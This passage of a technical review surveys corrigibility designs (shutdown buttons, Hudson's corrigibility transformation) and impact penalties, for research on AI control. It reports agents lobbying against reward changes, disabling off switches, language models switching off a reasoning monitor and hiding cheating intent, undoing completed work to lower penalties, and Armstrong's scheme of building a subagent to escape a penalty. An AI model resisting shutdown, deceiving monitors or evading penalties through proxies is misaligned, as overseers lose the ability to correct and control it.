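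Holtman states that the finished design satisfies all five desiderata, but assumes the fourth, on subagents, without proving it. Holtman's reason is that an agent unsure which tasks it will face next will generally want helpers that it can stop and redirect. That seems plausible, but even if the agent can control its helpers, R_S gives it no reason to stop or redirect the engine plant once the button is pressed.

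The design also has to address whether the agent keeps its reward function. Holtman attributes some of the pessimism in *Corrigibility* to a model in which the utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can alter it. Putting the function inside the world gives the agent a reason to protect it, including the part that takes over after the button is pressed. This protection is limited. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars to delete its correction term. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6, and then started lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. But a very large penalty would also lead an agent in a more complex world to devote large resources to protection against giant meteorites, or to pay off anyone who made a barely credible threat to alter its goals.

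Holtman's follow-up replaces the button with a terminal through which people can upload any new reward function. In this version, if the factory keeps building petrol cars after an update, people conclude that something has broken, and three steps later they attack the petrol line. The agent always obeys updates, so the attack never happens. But its compensation for an update equals what it would have earned in an imagined future where it ignored the update, and that future includes the attack. An update therefore leaves the agent worse off again, and at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8 it lobbied for a delay. At powers of 1 and above it did not lobby, a result Holtman finds encouraging. The apparent reason is that a stronger agent could hold off the attack in the imagined future.

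The fault is much the same as the one with the bombs, although Taylor reached it through interventions and Holtman through compensation. Both methods depend on what the agent would get by carrying on after people have tried to stop it, and that depends on how people treat an agent that has just disobeyed them.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

None of these designs gives the agent a reason to make sure that people ask for shutdown when they should. Carey and Everitt put this requirement into the target itself. Their model contains a first decision by the agent, a request (or none) from the human, a second decision by the agent, and the event of the agent *and its subagents* shutting down. It also contains the human's true utility U, with 0 as a neutral level. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

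- *Obedience*: if the human asks for shutdown, the agent and its subagents shut down with probability 1, even if the request comes from outside the normal course of events.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down. The human may also ask more often than this.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

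Caution is required because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, a vigilant human might never ask it to shut down if that would cut the power to a hospital.

An agent that meets all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, vigilance guarantees that the human requests shutdown, and obedience guarantees that the agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as if it had always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

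Carey and Everitt then ask whether such an agent leaves people in control if they change their minds. A policy is *non-obstructive* if the human does at least as well with it as with shutdown, both under their present values and under a range of other values, with the human behaving in each case as they would if they held those values. Alexander Turner had suggested this property as a reason to want corrigibility, and Michael Dennis had suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to get it. Carey and Everitt's theorem partly confirms this. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in values and behaviour that preserves vigilance.

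Obedience and vigilance are both sufficient and necessary under the theorem. They are sufficient because the human is assumed to stay vigilant after the change and the agent's response to a request does not depend on the human's values, so the earlier proof still applies. They are necessary because, if the agent sometimes ignores a request or the human sometimes fails to make a needed one, one can construct a human for whom that lapse is bad enough to bring expected utility below that of shutdown. The definition therefore requires probability 1, which excludes a chatbot that usually works out what its user wants.

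The theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance. Someone who is happy with an agent counts as vigilant even if they pay it no attention. If their values then change and they remain inattentive, the theorem no longer applies. It also doesn't cover caution, so a non-obstructive agent can still make itself indispensable.

The agent that cures cancer while manipulating people for more computing power meets the definition because vigilance depends on the net value of letting the agent continue. If the cure adds 100 units of value and the manipulation removes 30, continuing is worth 70, and a vigilant human need not object. The agent can even manipulate people into being vigilant and still meet the definition, provided it does enough good to make up for it.

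Carey and Everitt hold that an agent meeting the definition cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. The claim about withholding information looks too strong. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 10 or −4, and only the agent knows which. A human who knew it was worth −4 would stop it. Without that knowledge, the human expects an average of 3, which is better than shutdown, and so counts as vigilant without requesting shutdown. The agent can keep quiet, carry out the bad version half the time, and still meet all three conditions.

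Carey and Everitt also use the definition to compare the indifference methods. They prove that causal indifference can produce a fully instructable agent if an obedient policy exists and the best policy under causal indifference is cautious and keeps the human vigilant. Utility indifference also requires that the agent can still obey no matter what it did first, and this condition fails when the agent has built runaway machinery. Even when the condition holds, utility indifference achieves only a weaker form of instructability, in which the agent never actually ignores a request but might ignore one that its plans had ruled out. So in this framework, too, causal indifference repairs the problem with subagents.

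Both results depend on the bridging assumption that an agent with no stake in the request will leave the human vigilant. That assumption is false in the example of the manipulated overseer, and neither theorem implies that the agent has a motive to make it true. Anyone who applies either theorem has to establish the assumption separately for the particular agent and human involved.

To get round this, Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that imposes the three conditions as constraints and lets the agent maximise any objective within them. They prove that it works whenever some policy satisfies the constraints, which follows immediately from the definition. But vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility function, and corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in specifying that function. A designer who could write down U could build an agent to maximise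 it and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and treat the definition as a standard for methods that do not need U. For vigilance, they suggest AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, agents that explain the consequences of their plans, and tools that detect lying; for caution, they suggest impact penalties. They expect some of these methods to fall short of the required certainty. Obedience does not refer to U, but it requires the agent to understand what counts as shutdown, which is hard for a system that runs an electricity grid or has handed its work to other agents. The target is closer to what people want than indifference was, and it is correspondingly harder to check.

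### The corrigibility transformation

In October 2025, Hudson proposed a method meant to make agents with nearly any goal obedient. He presented it as a poster at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The method starts by letting the agent refuse, without penalty, an order to shut down or change its goal. The button sends a request, and with every action the agent also chooses whether it would accept such a request.

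The next step is to estimate Q(a, refuse) under the original goal, which is the total reward the agent could expect from action a if it refused any request. The transformed goal gives the agent this amount for action a, *whether or not it refuses*, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward.

In the running example, finished work is worth 10, jamming the button costs 1, and people press with probability 0.5. With δ = 1, the four choices have these values:

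| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Jam the button, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Jam the button, accept requests | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, refusing the request is better than jamming the button, because jamming loses some value and refusing loses none. The transformed goal uses the "refuse" values to rank the actions, so jamming stays unattractive, and the bonus then leads the agent to accept. The agent receives the bonus even if no request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. The arm in the coin example doesn't help the agent, for a similar reason. If the agent were going to refuse the request, the coin would be worth 5 with or without the arm.

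Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if removing the effect of requests sent through designated channels would not change the set of best actions in any situation. In other words, the agent never chooses an action because it avoids such a request. The transformation provably produces a corrigible goal and loses no performance until a request arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to its own survival, and that the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its goal. Hudson counts the first, second, third and fifth desiderata as satisfied.

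For the fourth, Hudson adds two elements. First, the agent can also refuse requests on behalf of every agent it creates, which removes the advantage of creating agents that would not accept them. Second, it receives a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating an agent that would not accept requests or would not pass this property on. The theorem assumes a list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson leaves the definition of "creating an agent" open. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals* (2025), an essay that preceded the paper, Hudson doubts that a complete definition is possible but hopes that a trained system could learn the category. Too broad a category would reduce performance somewhat but would not endanger the guarantee. Hudson's assumption is more explicit than Holtman's assumption about subagents, but it leaves the same gap.

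Hudson tested the method on small grids. One experiment used a grid like the earlier one but with two shutdown tiles, each with its own disabling button. Only one tile was a designated channel. When the other tile was already off, agents trained on the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs. That is about the maximum, because the tile sent a signal only 90% of the time. Agents trained in the standard way accepted in 8%. An agent with no power to refuse still resisted shutdown, taking the detour to disable the designated tile in 80% of runs. Free refusal is meant to make that behaviour pointless.

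In a second experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to switch to a policy that avoided unripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98% of these requests, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large reward for accepting did about as well where fruit was plentiful, but where it was scarce they accepted only 74% of requests, compared with 95% for the transformed agents.

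The 2026 version adds a test on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave them programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time on average. With the transformed goal in the prompt, the figure was 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none. They still cheated on 92% of the tasks, as expected, because the method is meant to leave the pursuit of the original goal unchanged. However, the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the result mostly shows that models follow this instruction. The experiment did not test whether training on a transformed reward would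 produce the same restraint, which Hudson suggests as a next step.

The theorem guarantees no loss of performance, but the agent has to refuse sometimes during training to get good estimates of what would happen if it refused. A commenter on the essay, Adrià, objected that this means running an uncorrected agent for many steps, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that one could start from a model that already understands the world well, and that the danger of training outside a simulation is not specific to this method.

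Adrià also questioned the assumption that agents reason causally, counting only the effects of the present choice. The argument requires that an agent not give up immediate reward to benefit its later selves, but an agent might do this if it saw its present choice as tied to theirs. Hudson expects ordinary training to favour causal reasoning and suggests training for it explicitly if necessary, but is not confident that this would be robust, and lists the reliance on causal reasoning among the main theoretical limitations.

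The guarantee covers only designated channels. Hudson accepts that the agent keeps its incentive to resist other attempts to stop it, and hopes that people will try the designated channels first. However, the problem with the bombs seems to come back. The agent ranks its actions by what would happen if it refused a request, and people might then try to stop it by other means. It therefore has a reason to prepare against those means, even though it will accept the request when it comes. Hudson also notes that an agent may block shutdown as a side effect of something else. The agent that took the button's robotic arm apart for paperclips would still do so if the parts were worth enough.

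Hudson claims only obedience among Carey and Everitt's three conditions, and leaves vigilance and caution to the goal that the designer transforms. He imagines a machine whose only goal is making paperclips, and which a person stops partway through a takeover by saying "please stop". The machine would stop, but somebody has to notice the takeover in time, and a goal that is only about paperclips gives the machine no reason to mention it.

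## Impact penalties and the incentive to undo completed work

An impact penalty is meant to limit what a machine breaks while it is running, which the shutdown designs do not do. It deducts reward when the machine changes the world relative to a baseline. The intended property is that the machine does its job without needless damage, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which damage is needless. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two tasks. An agent walking from A to B should go round a vase on the shortest path, but an agent making an omelette has to break some eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette as well. A penalty is more flexible because a large reward for the omelette can outweigh it, while the small gain from a shorter walk cannot.

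At each time step, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

This is the earlier R − λD applied step by step, with β in place of λ. The term d measures how far the actual state s deviates from the baseline state s′. The formal target is an agent that maximises this total. The designer must choose the baseline and the deviation measure, and nearly every failure below comes from one of these choices.

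### Three baselines and three measures of deviation

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- *Starting state*: the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Inaction*: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- *Stepwise inaction*: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, with all its earlier actions left as they were. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this one.

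Two of the deviation measures rely on *reachability*. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over the agent's possible policies. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, which is the *undiscounted* case, distance does not matter, and any state that the agent is sure to reach eventually scores 1.

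| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ) | How hard is it to get from here to the baseline state? |
| Relative reachability | average over all states s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0) | How much harder is it to reach states in general from here than from the baseline? |
| Attainable utility | average over a set of rewards r of \|Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)\| | How much has the agent's ability to earn various rewards changed? |

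In the last row, Vᵣ(s) is the most of reward r that an agent could collect from state s if it pursued nothing else.

The unreachability penalty hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. The relative reachability penalty increases as more states become unreachable. If breaking one vase puts 10 of 100 states permanently out of reach, the undiscounted deviation is 0.1, and if the damage removes 60 states, it is 0.6.

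Attainable utility depends on which auxiliary rewards are in the set. Turner and colleagues reason that the designer's stated reward is probably wrong in some way, and that an agent that can still pursue many other goals can probably pursue the right one once someone corrects the mistake. They drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five made the agent careful in small test worlds.

Relative reachability, as written above, counts only losses of ability, while attainable utility also counts gains. Either measure can use either rule, and Krakovna and colleagues tested both rules.

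### The rescued vase

In one test world, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Each episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to move the vase to safety and then stay put.

With the inaction baseline, the comparison is with a world where nobody intervened and the vase broke. An intact vase is therefore a deviation. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the agent takes the vase off in the first step, that the deviation is 0.1 for every step in which the vase has been saved, and that β is 10. The agent then loses 1 per step. If it stays put, its total is

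50 − 20 × 1 = 30.

If it collects the 50 and puts the vase back, and the vase has broken after four steps, the actual world matches the baseline from then on. The total is

50 − 4 × 1 = 46.

So the agent rescues the vase, takes its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break. This is called *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes the effects of its work, including the wanted ones, to lower the penalty.

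Changing β does not help, because putting the vase back scores 50 − 0.4β and staying put scores 50 − 2β, which is lower for any positive β. If β is over 25, an agent that had to keep the vase would do better not to rescue it, but rescuing it and then breaking it still scores higher than not rescuing it until β reaches 125. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a missed aim. The agent's model of the conveyor belt is perfect, and it maximises exactly the quantity the designer wrote down.

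The stepwise baseline removes the incentive because it penalizes each action only once. Taking the vase off incurs a penalty of 1, which leaves 49. From then on, doing nothing is the baseline, so staying put incurs no penalty, but putting the vase back would be a new deviation and incur another.

### The uneaten sushi

Comparing the world with its starting state also avoids the problem with the vase, since the vase was whole at the start. But this comparison fails when the world changes by itself. In another test world, the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent knocks the sushi off the belt.

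Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. Under the starting-state baseline, this counts as damage, although the agent didn't cause it. Because saving the dish takes the agent no extra time, even a small penalty is enough to make it take the person's meal away. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The inaction baseline prevents it, because the person would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

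The penalty itself causes the bad behaviour in both worlds. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 in the vase world and 0.8 in the sushi world.

### Which combinations failed

Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each state and updates it with experience. They trained for 10,000 episodes, phasing out random exploration over the first 9,000, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each combination, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

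In a third world, a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could take a quick route and push the box into a corner, where it would stay for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to one side. In a fourth, the agent could disable an off switch to reach its goal before the episode ended. The results with the inaction baseline were as follows.

| Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
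|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | pass | fail | pass | pass |
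| Attainable utility, losses only | pass | mixed | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, all changes | pass | fail | pass | pass |

No row passes all four tests. Most of the failures with the vase scored 0, meaning that the agent put it back. The undiscounted versions that count only losses avoid this failure because an agent holding an intact vase can still reach every broken-vase state by breaking it. If distance does not matter, rescuing the vase therefore removes none of the agent's options, and the agent incurs no penalty that it could avoid by undoing the rescue. With discounting, the broken-vase states are a few steps further away than in the baseline, and that small difference is enough to cause offsetting.

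But under the version of relative reachability that avoids offsetting, the agent disables its off switch. Turner and colleagues explain that an agent that avoids shutdown has more options than one that has been switched off, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalize avoiding shutdown. Counting gains as well discourages this, but then the rescued vase is a deviation again, because states where it is intact cannot be reached in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues add that counting gains may also discourage the agent from making improvements that people want.

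The starting-state baseline did no better overall. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 on the sushi test. Unreachability passed, but only because the belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach and the penalty is always at its maximum. Unreachability failed the box test with this baseline, as it did with every other.

With the stepwise baseline, every version of relative reachability and attainable utility passed the first three tests. Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise results for the off switch, but Turner and colleagues did. Their agent, which combined the stepwise baseline with attainable utility and counted gains as well as losses, passed all five of their tests, including the vase and the off switch. It disabled the switch when they changed it to count only losses, and it put the vase back when they gave it the inaction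 baseline.

This is good evidence about the failures, because some combinations scored 0 even with their best β. It is weaker evidence about the successes, because Krakovna and colleagues chose β using a score that reflected what the designer really wanted, and a designer who could calculate that score would hardly need a penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a very cautious agent and lowering the penalty's weight until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reply in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

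### Delayed effects and a car on a winding road

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the falling vase, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

Turner and colleagues found a version of this problem with the off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is running, with a discount factor of 0.996. An agent that disables the switch now can collect a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so it could collect 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, even though disabling it lets the agent run forever instead of being shut down. A version of their agent that made only this one-step comparison disabled the switch.

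The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*. The agent uses a world model to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for a while, and compares this with what would happen if it did nothing from the start. In the off-switch case, the agent is running at the end of one predicted future and shut down at the end of the other, so the penalty is large. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues took a weighted average over all later moments, so that delayed effects would also count.

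Rollouts can mismeasure impact when doing nothing is not a sensible thing to imagine. An agent driving a car on a winding road, for example, would crash if it stopped steering at any point. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee is lost in the baseline anyway. Rollouts can also make the penalty too large. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that wants to jump. In the rollout it jumps and then does nothing, so it cannot prepare to land, and it is penalized for a fall that would never have happened.

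Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues hold that it should be a safe policy. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe it as whatever happens by default, good or bad, and use it to filter out events that the agent did not cause. That seems right for the sushi example. It works less well for the car example, because the crash is the default only because the agent got the car up to speed. The inaction baseline would avoid this problem if the agent started from a parked car, but not if it took over from a human driver on the motorway, where doing nothing from the start would also end in a crash.

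A designer could define "doing nothing" as following the road, but each task would need its own definition. This weakens the appeal of an impact penalty, which was meant to work without anyone listing in advance what the agent must leave alone.

### Closing the door

Sometimes people want an agent to undo what it has done. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. Unless it closes the door again, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall.

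Suppose reaching the shop is worth 10, breaking the vase carries a penalty of 3, and closing the door takes time worth 1. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty of 3 when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout where the agent does nothing more. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, and closing the door to prevent it does not cancel the penalty. Leaving the door open is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and closing it is worth at most 10 − 3 − 1 = 6, so the agent leaves it open. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a house where the door never opened. If the broken vase is penalized only once, leaving the door open is still worth 7, but closing it is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

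Victoria Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) gives an example with a worse outcome in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent accelerates along a straight road, and by default the car keeps going at the same speed, through a red light and into a pedestrian. When the agent accelerates, the stepwise penalty immediately counts the future collision against it. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the agent would probably receive a further penalty for braking.

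The stepwise baseline does not count the effects of the agent's earlier actions, so it avoids offsetting but also gives the agent no incentive to clean up. The inaction baseline counts all of those effects and rewards the agent for reversing them, including the work it was built to do. Lindner and colleagues use the purpose of the task, which neither baseline includes, to distinguish effects the agent should undo from those it should leave alone. People want the agent to close the door it opened, since that was only a means of getting to the shop. Keeping the vase on the conveyor belt intact was the purpose of the task, so they do not want that undone.

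### Attempts to have both

Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the finished work. Even though a designer cannot list everything the agent should not do, they should be able to specify what the task requires, including that the vase stays intact. In the conveyor-belt example, the designer could spread the reward of 50 over the 20 steps, giving 2.5 for each step in which the vase is safe, or 1.5 after the penalty of 1. Keeping the vase safe for all 20 steps would still earn the agent 20 × 1.5 = 30, but breaking it after four steps would now earn only 4 × 1.5 = 6.

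Lindner and colleagues make three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear point of completion at which such a reward could begin. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. In the example, it would lose 15 in reward if it were shut down halfway through. The last objection looks the most serious, because it brings back the problem that the shutdown button was supposed to solve. Whether the agent acts on this incentive would depend on how heavily the penalty function penalizes avoiding shutdown, and the versions that count only losses don't penalize it at all.

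Vika also suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the agent has collected its reward of 50, the baseline starts from a world with the vase off the belt, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it there. The agent still has a reason to close the door, because it earns nothing until it gets to the shop, and the penalty covers the open door until then. This handles both examples, provided that rewards are rare and come only when the agent has achieved something. Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. If the agent earned one for stepping outside, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the agent would again have no reason to close it.

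Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper tries to put the whole approach on a firmer footing. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Their agent therefore receives extra reward for being able to complete a range of possible future tasks, each of which consists in reaching some state. To prevent interference, it gets credit for a future task only up to what it could have achieved after doing nothing. In a deterministic world, the credit for task i is

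min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)),

where s is the actual state and s′ is the inaction baseline. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, Vᵢ(s′) is 0 for any task involving it, and the agent gains nothing by taking it away.

They define an *interference incentive* as existing when, with the task reward set to zero and only the extra reward left, some policy does better than the baseline policy. They prove that no such incentive exists in deterministic worlds. This follows from the formula, because the credit can never exceed Vᵢ(s′) and doing nothing earns exactly that.

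The theorem does not rule out offsetting, because the definition it uses covers only an agent with no task reward. Such an agent never rescues the vase, so it has no rescue to undo. The incentive to offset appears only after an agent has left the baseline to earn reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that in deterministic worlds their method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In their earlier experiments, an agent using discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline put the vase back, so the new method probably also needs a suitable task reward to prevent offsetting. They still recommend the inaction baseline over the stepwise one, reversing their choice of about a year earlier, because they consider missed delayed effects the greater danger.

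Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would have to preserve the effects of the completed task but could undo other effects. The vase's survival is an effect of taking it off the belt, so the agent would have to preserve it. The draught from the open door is not an effect of arriving at the shop, so the agent could undo it. This captures the distinction better than any baseline does, but it requires a correct graph and a task with a clear goal. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks that earn reward bit by bit as an open question and conclude that "offsetting is still an unsolved problem".

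*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a compromise that lets the agent offset its effects only within a limited period. The agent would plan several steps at once and compare the result with doing nothing over the same steps. It could then close a door it had just opened, but would have no reason to reverse something it did years ago, which other people may have come to rely on. Within the period it might still undo its own work, so the limit would not have saved the vase. Effects that arrive after the period would not be penalized. Naiff and Goel think unwanted offsetting may do little harm if it is quick, but that depends on the work.

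### Change is not the same as damage

Even with a perfect baseline, the penalty measures how much the world has changed, not whether the change was bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a small mass of poison over one that produces a larger mass of oxygen. Making the penalty heavier or lighter only affects whether the plant runs.

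*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing with a person's life at stake. The setting comes from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a valuable water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and vats stand in its way. Tong and colleagues gave it a penalty based on attainable utility, with random auxiliary rewards and the stepwise baseline. When the vats were empty, the penalty raised the share left intact from 3.8% to 99.5% in the simplest layout. With a person trapped in the vat, 99.7% of the vats stayed intact and the agent rescued the person 0.3% of the time.

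An agent without the penalty rescued the person 98.7% of the time in that layout, but only because the vat was on the shortest path. When the rescue required a detour, the agent made it 0% of the time in one layout and 3.5% in another. Tong and colleagues solved the problem by adding a reward that applies the same auxiliary value functions from the trapped person's position. The agent then rescued the person 99.8% of the time and still avoided empty vats. The added reward gives some indication of whom a change helps or hurts, which the penalty does not. The test took place in a grid of a few squares with one other person, who never moves.

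*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language model agents. It replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from other overseers and adjusts the penalty's weight as harm occurs.

Other recent work on language models does not use a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of changes the user had authorised, and any other change counted as collateral damage. The models caused collateral damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this. When a user asks the model to forward an email and two emails fit the description, the model should ask which one, but in 38.8% of such runs it made a change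 without asking. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs caused collateral damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the equivalent failure in coding agents "harmful success" and warns that a finished task may reassure users who would otherwise have looked for the damage.

A list of authorised changes removes the agent's incentive to break the vase. The list includes the work the user asked for, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it. The test also checks each change as well as the final state, so the agent cannot cancel an unauthorised change by reversing it afterwards. But closing the door would be a violation unless somebody had authorised it, and somebody has to write a new list for every task. That is feasible for 201 office tasks, but impact penalties were meant to spare the designer this work. So far, the list has been used to measure damage after it happens, not to train an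 agent to avoid it.

The penalties also share a limitation, whichever baseline they use. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility and the future-task reward protect the agent's *own* options. In most of the test worlds, damage to the surroundings reduces what the agent can do, so protecting its options also protects the surroundings. Alexander Turner, commenting on Vika's post, gave the counterexample of a vase on the other side of the planet. Breaking it makes no difference to anything the agent might pursue, so the penalty is close to zero. An agent can also exploit this limitation deliberately by building a second agent while leaving its own abilities unchanged.

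## Impact penalties that an agent can escape by building another agent

Alexander Turner wanted to penalize changes in attainable utility to limit an agent's power, as well as to keep the agent easy to correct. Control of a bank or a power grid helps with almost any goal, so an agent that seizes either becomes better able to pursue many goals it was not given. Turner conjectured that agents with bad goals cause catastrophes because they seek this kind of power. If so, an agent that gains no power to reach other goals should not take control of much, and the designer can achieve this without describing what people value. Turner calls the method *attainable utility preservation* and, on the podcast AXRP (2021), described it as an addition to a partial goal such as "Make me widgets".

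The penalty compares Q-values. Qᵣ(s, a) is the most of reward r that the agent could expect to collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only r. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for a is

Σᵣ |Qᵣ(s, a) − Qᵣ(s, ∅)|,

summed over the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues divide this by Σᵣ Qᵣ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter, and give the result the weight λ. Both Q-values describe what *this agent* could achieve by its own choices from the next turn on. In February 2020, Stuart Armstrong showed how an agent could take advantage of that.

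### A robot that stays two moves from a teleporter

In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), Armstrong describes a robot in a very long corridor. It earns a reward of 1 when any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters. A robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designer adds one auxiliary reward, for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting.

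Suppose the red button is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9, so that reaching it in n turns is worth 100 × 0.9ⁿ. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter and needs a third turn to jump. Before scaling, its options are:

| Action this turn | Turns to the red button, including this one | Q-value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 65.6 | 0 |
| Step towards a teleporter | 3 | 72.9 | 7.3 |
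| Step away from the teleporters | 5 | 59.0 | 6.6 |
| Step along the corridor, staying two moves away | 4 | 65.6 | 0 |
| Attach a part to another robot | 4 | 65.6 | 0 |

If λ is large, the robot zigzags down the corridor and never comes closer than two moves to a teleporter. So far the penalty works. But the parts of another robot are lying within reach, and assembling them does not require going anywhere. The robot can therefore do the following:

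1. It assembles the subagent without its legs. It is still two moves from a teleporter, so the penalty is 0.
2. It programs the subagent with a rule. If the first robot heads for the red button, the subagent makes sure that it gets there exactly as fast as it would have alone. If the first robot does anything else, the subagent does whatever earns the main reward.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. Its own route to the red button is as long as before, so the penalty is again 0.
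4. It does nothing for ever. The penalty is now |Qᵣ(s, ∅) − Qᵣ(s, ∅)|, which is 0 whatever the subagent does.

The subagent sees that the first robot is not heading for the red button, so it teleports to the blue button. If assembly takes 10 turns and the subagent needs another 4, including one to watch the first robot, the main reward is worth 0.9¹⁴ = 0.23. Walking the corridor would take 40 turns and reduce the reward to 0.9⁴⁰ = 0.015. Armstrong adds that if the reward required the first robot to reach the button itself, the subagent could cripple it and carry it there.

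The penalty misses all this because it measures only the first robot's abilities, which never change. The penalty depends on what would happen if that robot pursued the red button, and the subagent's program makes that hypothetical case harmless. Nothing restrains the subagent in practice, so the penalty again misses its aim.

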